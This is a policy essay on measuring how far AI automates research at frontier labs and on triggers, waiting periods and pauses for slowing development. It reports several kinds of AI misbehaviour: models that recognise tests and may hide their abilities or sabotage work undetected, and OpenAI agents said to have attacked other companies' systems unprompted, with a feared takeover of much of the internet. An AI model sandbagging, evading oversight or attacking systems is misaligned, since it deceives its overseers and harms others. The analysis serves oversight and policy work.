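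### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In September 2026 both companies published figures on how they use AI in research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that AI led under 1% of its research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

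Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale of automation designed by Epoch AI. They rated 26% of the work as led by AI, and over 90% as work in which AI was at least a collaborator. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that AI "leads" when it does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Work can therefore count as AI-led even if a person steered it several times, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that the company could do without 26% of its researchers.

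A company that uses its own models as judges can rate far more work than people could read, but an error in the models' judgment affects every rating. If the error stays the same, the trend may still be informative, but a company that changes the judging model or its instructions would need to re-rate some old work to show that the scores are comparable.

Chan and colleagues put the share of work led by AI at 1% in March. By August it was 26%, so the odds that AI led a given piece of work had doubled about once a month. If the odds kept doubling at that rate, the share would pass 50% about six weeks later. Sarma and colleagues suggest, as an example, that policymakers should reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A company that published quarterly could cross such a threshold between reports. The trend may well slow because the remaining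 work is probably harder to automate, but a trigger shouldn't depend on that.

OpenAI's figures cover different things. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its measurements included the following:

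- By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than people's.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
- In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.
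- Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention.

The first figure counts agents' running time even when they fail, so it doesn't mean that every researcher has gained three colleagues. Four agents failing to fix the same bug would add four agents' worth of running time. OpenAI also had much more computing power than in early 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The interventions are more informative because they show that people were still needed in the middle of fairly short tasks.

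High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the text that agents produced. This suggests that people still choose the direction of research, but planning takes fewer words than code, so its share could stay small even if AI took over most of it. Some of the incidental evidence is harder to dismiss, because it was not set up to measure automation, so nobody had a reason to manipulate it. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance had fallen.

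None of these figures directly measures the speed of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an outside assessment published by METR in November found development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. These comparisons have different baselines. A company can move twice as fast as last year partly because it has more chips and staff. A trigger that refers to a doubling therefore has to specify the baseline.

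### Why the share of code written by AI says little

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and OpenAI and Google also report 75% or more. This share is simple to calculate and seems to measure how close a company is to full automation.

The share of code written by AI is a flawed signal because it counts code regardless of its value. If an engineer who writes 100 useful lines a day has an agent add 900 lines of tests and throwaway scripts, AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's useful output has barely changed. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument and includes a guess that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of the code.

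As with software releases, extra code can pile up at the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as AI-written code grew. Such a company could raise AI's share of code without finishing projects any sooner. Automating review could speed it up a great deal, even if AI's share of code stayed the same.

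Finally, the figure can rise only from 90% to 100%, while the agents behind it go from finishing what an engineer types to running whole projects. A trigger based on it would have fired before most of the change it was meant to detect.

### Three estimates of coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so at 2x they work twice as fast as they would without it. This measure is closer to what a trigger needs, but the best-known estimates of it differ enormously.

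METR's 2025 trial had the strongest design. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84x. But the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%, which would be an uplift of 1.25x, about one and a half times the measured value.

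The trial assigned AI to tasks at random, so the developers couldn't save it for the easy ones. But the trial was small, and its developers already knew their code so well that an AI assistant had little to add. They also used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's.

METR's later study, with newer tools, estimated uplift at between 1.04x and 1.2x, depending on the group of developers. By then, many developers disliked working without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and the true uplift was probably higher. METR decided to change the study's design as a result. Anyone who uses such a trial as a trigger will face the same problem, because the more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it.

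In Anthropic's April 2026 survey, staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive on average. They were using Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than any in METR's 2025 trial, at a company organised around AI, so some of the difference is surely real. But the survey had no comparison group, and people may count work they would not have done without AI. For example, an engineer who builds four dashboards in the time one used to take is four times as productive only if the other three were worth building.

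| | METR's 2025 trial | METR's later study | Anthropic's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experienced open-source developers | Open-source developers | Anthropic's own staff |
| Method | Random assignment of tasks | Random assignment, with many people or tasks missing | Staff's own estimates |
| Uplift | 0.84x | 1.04x to 1.2x | 4x |
| Likely error | Little relevance to newer tools and other work | Too low | Probably too high |

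A trigger set at 2x would have fired on Anthropic's survey but not on either of METR's studies, so its wording must specify the kind of study, the workers, the tasks and the tools. One sensible option is to use frequent, cheap surveys as an alarm and a controlled trial as confirmation, although the trial would add months to the response time. Surveys also become less reliable over time, because after a few years engineers may no longer remember how long their work took without AI.

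Even an accurate figure for uplift doesn't translate directly into the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would double overall progress, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implies that doubling it would take a speed-up nearer 40x.

### How the wording of a survey can hide a risk

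An earlier staff survey at Anthropic shows how much a survey's usefulness depends on its questions. The company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research.

The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance of replacement was 40%, the company could have reported unanimous agreement that it was unlikely. Readers couldn't have told this result from one where everybody thought the chance was 1%.

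METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies further problems with the survey. Its introduction told staff that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level, and the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked the five employees whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those whose answers were reassuring. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

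METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also objected that research could speed up greatly before AI had fully automated it, an objection that applies equally to Anthropic's replacement test.

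### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is based on test results rather than people's opinions. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success. It describes task difficulty, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might take one hour to finish a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, or might fail at it.

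Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads an 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and that the 80% horizon is always much shorter. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's fitted curves have their own slopes, but their horizons also shrink as the required success rate rises. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about the 80% and 99% horizons than the 50% horizon.

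This is one reason why people haven't agreed on a time horizon that would mark the full automation of research. They disagree about how reliable AI would have to be, which depends on how easily someone can detect and repair a failure, and about which tasks matter. METR concentrates on software engineering because success is clear and agents can check their own work, whereas a research project can go on for months before anyone knows whether the idea was good. A research team also has to divide up work, notice when a project has stopped being worthwhile and agree on what to do next. A longer horizon on separate tasks is only indirect evidence that AI can do these things.

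Policymakers could still choose a value that would prompt a closer look. Sarma and colleagues suggest the ability to complete several-week software projects without help. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But a two-week project takes about 80 working hours, and METR's tasks may not be long enough to measure that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what it could measure without new tasks, even though it had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. A trigger set beyond the longest reliable measurement might not fire until somebody had taken the time to build a longer test.

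### Gaming, secrecy and models that recognise tests

Attaching consequences to a metric changes people's reasons for reporting it. A company seeking customers and recruits has reason to publish impressive automation figures and leave out weak ones. If the same figures could lead to restrictions, it has reason to understate them. For example, a company could report less work in Anthropic's "leads" category by requiring a person to click "approve" halfway through each task and then counting the work as collaboration. The definitions used in a trigger should therefore be fixed before the company nears the limit, and an outsider should rate a sample of the same work.

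Test scores can also mislead because questions from public sources can end up in training data, which makes a model look more able than it is. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so tests for misalignment may understate it. If a model hid its research ability in the same way, an ability trigger could fire late or not at all. Records from real work offer some protection, because if a model deliberately failed a research test but was speeding up the company's projects, its scores would not match the company's rate of progress. Records of sabotage are less reassuring, because a model that is good at avoiding detection would leave few incidents to count.

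Even an honest outside assessment may not let the public check the evidence. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

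The terms were better than in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't. By the autumn, METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A government that wanted to base a legal trigger on such an assessment would need to see the evidence itself, under confidentiality rules.

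### From measurements to limits

Bodkin and colleagues found in October 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had turned its published metrics into triggers by proposing values at which they would lead to limits. In their safety policies, both companies name rates of progress that matter, but neither has said what should happen if, for instance, AI leads 60% of the research or agents need human help in only 10% of long tasks.

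Choosing those values is hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines for it. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger it is meant to prevent. A 50% limit on AI-led work is easy to state, but nobody has shown that staying just below it is safe.

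*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which companies could adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

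Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One weakness is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its research agents much better without moving any closer to the limit.

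Bodkin and colleagues would instead test whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. In their proposed "comprehension audits", independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and question the people in charge of it, as examiners do at a thesis defence. The staff can't use AI during the audit. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain a model's internal workings better than the rest of the field can.

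If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. This sets a clear point for action without requiring anyone to decide what percentage of automation is dangerous. On the gradual picture, audits should show understanding declining as AI's output grows. After a sudden jump, audits would help only if auditors happened to examine the affected work in time.

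Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grew. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But comprehension audits are still only a proposal, and they would not directly limit speed, because a team could understand every change it made and still move much faster than governments could follow.

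These ideas work only if someone outside the company receives reliable data. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company acting alone may be reluctant to measure or share its degree of automation, because it fears helping competitors or attracting regulation. Rules shared by all companies would reduce that problem, and OpenAI itself argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

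Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, recommend that policymakers consider standard reports from AI companies to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, gains in algorithmic efficiency, how companies oversee their internal AI systems, and incidents involving those systems. They would also show how companies divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers, which would help economists estimate whether automated research could keep accelerating. Stronger requirements would apply mainly to companies with the most capable research systems.

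Governments could go further and require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. Anthropic has said it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice a change in days rather than waiting for the next quarterly report, and can ask staff about anything that looks odd. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and it may be most tempted to do so when the measurements begin to look alarming.

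## Deciding what a trigger sets off and how long it takes

An evaluator inside an AI company may notice a change within days, but somebody still has to act on it. Response time has four stages: people confirm that the signal is real, decide what to do, put the response in place, and wait for it to take effect. The last stage is easy to forget. If a government opens a retraining centre in six months and the course lasts a year, its first graduates will not start new jobs for eighteen months.

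Most of the delay comes from creating things that don't exist yet, including laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank banking law 22 months after Lehman Brothers did. Agencies then have to write detailed rules. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that this takes one to two years and that an enforceable rule takes four to six years in total, including time to fund and staff the agency. An emergency could shorten that. Governments move much faster with powers they already have. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls that required no new law.

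The estimates below are rough inferences from these precedents and from how long official statistics take to appear.

| Response | Confirm | Decide | Put in place | Take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits, with the formula already in law | 1–3 months | No time | About a month | At once | 2–4 months |
| Wage insurance, starting from nothing | 3–6 months | 8–22 months | 1–2 years | 1–6 months | 2–5 years |
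| Protecting models from leading states | Weeks | Weeks | Several years | When the last serious gap closes | Several years |
| A pause in training, if existing powers allow it | 1–3 months | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | At once | 1–4 months |
| A limit on the pace of AI research, under a new law | 1–3 months | 8–22 months | 1–2 years | At once | 2–4 years |

A response can wait for a signal if all four stages fit within the warning time. If only the time needed to create the response makes it too slow, a government or company should create it in advance and switch it on later. If even a finished response would come too late, it has to be in force already. In the median run of Davidson's model, economic statistics gave about five months of warning, which is enough time only for the longer benefits and the pause under existing powers.

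### Economic support

US unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state programme that replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited time. Its offices, records and payment systems are already in place, so it can quickly start paying current claimants for longer. Changing anything else about it is harder. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to every claim, partly because many states' computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's old wage.

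In the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026), Mary Beech recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits, broader and more uniform eligibility, and better data systems. She also wants to change employers' incentives. American employers usually pay more tax when former workers claim benefits, which gives them a reason to contest claims. Extending benefits from 26 weeks to 52 doesn't help someone whose claim the state rejected in the first week, so the eligibility rules have to be right before the trigger fires.

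Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes that the federal government guarantee a minimum benefit in every state and expand support automatically when layoffs spike. That would work well after a sudden jump in automation, but a layoff trigger would miss the fall in hiring seen so far.

A programme only for workers displaced by AI would have to establish whose job AI had taken, and companies' explanations can't settle that. Beech adds that such a programme could lapse if Congress failed to renew it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues for general support because nobody knows which workers will need it. If Congress had created subsidies for radiologists, it might have found that radiologists were doing fine. Officials can also confirm general benefits faster, because they don't have to settle what caused a rise in unemployment before paying.

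Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. If a programmer who earned $90,000 takes a job paying $50,000, insurance that covers half the difference for two years adds $20,000 a year to the new salary. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payment continues after the person starts work, so they have less reason to hold out for a job as good as the old one. Tawil's paper for the Carnegie Endowment recommends designing and piloting wage insurance now because it would be useful under several forecasts. A pilot would give the government tested rules, forms and software, and would remove most of the two-to-five-year delay shown in the table.

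But wage insurance does little for people who can't find any job, and retraining has the same weakness and is slower. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, draws three lessons from Jacob Leibenluft's study of why American aid to workers displaced by trade failed: aid should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices. On the gradual picture, a displaced bookkeeper could spend a year training for work that AI still does badly. After a jump, AI might be able to do the new job before the bookkeeper finished training, so cash would be more useful than a course.

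Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies for workers into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Benefits and wage insurance fit best under buffers, and retraining under shifts. According to Brookings, shaping AI's economic effects was barely on the federal agenda until 2026, so most of these ideas are still at the deciding stage.

Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues that policymakers must strengthen social insurance now, whatever happens to the labour market. Its case for acting before a signal is strong for eligibility rules and payment systems, because improving them would also help in an ordinary recession. The case is weaker for very expensive permanent benefits, which a government could legislate in advance and activate only when needed. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* warns against relying on one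 programme and questions whether the system could support millions of people after widespread job losses.

In an economic policy paper, Anthropic aims to give workers, firms and governments more time to adapt, and bases its recommendations on AI that exists now or will arrive within roughly a year. That fits the gradual picture. But if a new programme takes at least two years to set up, the AI it was designed for will be out of date before the first payment.

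### Security and safeguards

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
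|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when stealing the weights is a top priority |

Reaching the highest security level takes years because a state can attack in so many ways. The RAND report identifies 38, including bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. A developer who defends against 37 of them may still be attacked through the one that remains.

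Some of the defences also need new hardware. RAND suggests devices that run a model for customers but can't release its weights, and strict physical limits on how much data can leave a secure network. If the weights took up two terabytes and the only outgoing connection carried one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. The developer would have time to notice. But engineers have to design such limits into the data centre, and researchers who are used to moving weights freely have to work differently. Tighter security slows research, so a company in a race has a commercial reason to put off these changes.

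In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described American AI companies as far from secure against states. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh's *AI* newsletter (2026) adds that the company's own models did much of the finding. AI may therefore shorten the easier part of the response, fixing software flaws, but it is less help with replacing chips or vetting staff.

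Protection against leading states must therefore be in place before a developer trains a model worth stealing. A capability threshold that is triggered when the finished model passes a test comes several years too late, unless the developer is willing to stop and wait.

Safeguards against misuse by customers, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, are faster to build. If testing shows that a model's classifiers are too weak, the developer can improve them before release. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models for this reason. The developer can wait for the signal before acting because it controls when the public gets access. But employees may start using a model internally as soon as training ends, which would leave no time to improve safeguards first.

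### The petition and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for preparations for a slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 soon afterwards, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text.

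The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't call for a slowdown now, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about when, or whether, one would be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, thought the petition played down the danger.

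By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to start slowing down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

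In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He compared alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show relevant faults, so he now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

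In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
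4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle is a legally binding if-then commitment, so it depends on somebody recognising the threshold in time. The waiting period in the fourth starts whenever a significantly better model exists, whether or not anyone has found a danger, so regulators have little to confirm or decide.

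annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a similar rule could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which starts the clock. Until it runs out, the developer may use that version internally only for safety testing, though it may continue training it. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with it. The rule would still need a definition of "substantially more capable", and a developer could try to present a big improvement as several small ones.

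### What Anthropic's delays achieve

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others.

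These steps are voluntary, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone, but evaluators inside the company could.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long the measures would delay AI progress. The group ran its model of AI takeoff with and without each delay and compared when AI reached certain milestones. The six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, less than a tenth of its length, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research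 continues. Staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, then use what they have learned when pretraining starts in January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a delay of that length, Anthropic may lose much of its commercial lead but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

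The waiting periods do more, because they interrupt the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project modelled them as applying throughout takeoff. For the longer wait, it generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

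| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. As a simplified example, suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.25 times as fast as the previous one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would in 48 days with the new one, so the company loses 12 days. Over ten consecutive waits, it loses 120 days.

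If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, every 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when models improve in big jumps, and hardly at all when they improve slowly. This is useful for a government that doesn't know which picture is right. The AI Futures Project similarly notes that people who doubt that AI research will accelerate have less reason to object to a rule that would barely slow progress if they are right.

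Four extra months is still a small gain compared with the response times above. It would be enough time to extend unemployment benefits or examine a surprising new model, but not to build new secure hardware, and it is well short of Amodei's own "year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants companies to stop, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

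### Ways to slow AI research

Lawmakers could also limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is open to this but prefers blocking training and deployment when safety hasn't kept up, because that gives companies a reason to make their technology safer. A company that solved its safety problems could then continue, while a limit on computing would slow it as much as a careless company.

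The AI Futures Project disagrees, at least for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares Amodei's approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected, just as the response to a trigger may take longer than planned. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue.

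The two sides disagree about whether outsiders can judge safety well enough to reward it. Amodei's rule avoids delaying safe models if outsiders can do this. A limit that takes effect early loses some useful progress, but it doesn't depend on outsiders' judgement, which matters if that judgement is unreliable.

Domestic measures also differ in how much preparation they need. The AI Futures Project offers these options, starting with the simplest:

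- **A pause.** Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. The group thinks the government could require some form of pacing today with little setup.
- **Quotas.** At least 70% of computing power, for example, goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research that companies publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors inside the companies check the figures.
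- **An age limit.** Companies may use AI in their research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Auditors have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research.
- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors estimate the chance that each company's work causes a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum. This needs the most preparation, because the assessors and their methods have to be credible first.

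The pause can wait for a signal if the government has the legal power to order it. The quotas and age limit are measures to set up first and activate later. The group suggests piloting a safety quota of 5 to 20% immediately, to find out which results companies can publish without giving away their designs. Publication is meant to stop companies passing off capabilities research as safety research, because competitors would get for free any discovery a company had paid for.

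Economic theory gives some support to limiting speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology whose risks people learn about partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. It shows that a cap on the technology's growth rate, which the regulator adjusts over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how that learning works. A waiting period or a computing quota limits growth only indirectly, so regulators would still have to measure whether it was working.

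### The case for a longer international slowdown

Lifland doubts that any domestic measure can buy enough time. He and his colleagues don't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and they expect that making the risk very small will take many years. They estimated in August that American companies were 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American development stopped altogether, they thought China would take longer than that to catch up, about a year, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. After that year, the US can go slowly only if China does too.

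The group therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused any deal, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, and that careful development can make the risks very small. Whether he is right depends largely on how long alignment research takes, which nobody can yet estimate reliably.

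An international slowdown would have the longest response time of any measure here. The US and China would have to agree on terms and on inspectors, and each would want to detect hidden data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other. Monitoring equipment installed in advance could let data centres keep serving customers while proving that they weren't training new models. It makes sense to develop that equipment before the two governments agree on anything, because they could otherwise reach a deal that nobody can check.

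### Competition, government power and delayed benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how all the companies may be safer if they slow down together, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the others. A law that applies to every American company solves this within the US, but it does not bind Chinese companies.

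Supporters reply that the US lead leaves room for a limited slowdown, and that slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead produces only a very short lead, and a company that used a slowdown to protect its weights might end up further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US also has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chip exports. These replies are persuasive for delays of several months, but for a delay of several years they work only if China agrees to it.

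Governments could also abuse the power to stop AI development. An administration might block a company whose owner had criticised it and approve a friendlier competitor. The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling especially open to this abuse, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Quotas on computing power apply equally to every company, and a secret exemption would be easier to expose. Fixed rules also let governments respond faster, since officials have less to decide, but companies may find them easier to get around.

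Amodei would let the government block models but would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He still prefers government control to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

The remaining objection is that delay harms people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI by four months could mean four more months of deaths from diseases it could have cured. Money is also at stake. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market's value depends on expectations about AI.

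People could go on using existing models during the delay, and under the quotas companies would have more computing power available to run them. Whether the delay is worthwhile also depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A four-month delay gives up one three-hundredth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point. This calculation assumes that benefits to people later can make up for the deaths of others during the delay, which many would reject. It also assumes that companies use the four months to make AI safer, which a waiting period alone doesn't require.

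## What happened when triggers were approached or reached

Most of the response times above are estimates, because few AI triggers have fired. But between May 2025 and November 2026, AI companies and the US government faced several decisions of the kind that a trigger should settle in advance. Most involved Anthropic, which published the first safety policy with triggers and has explained its decisions in unusual detail.

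### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

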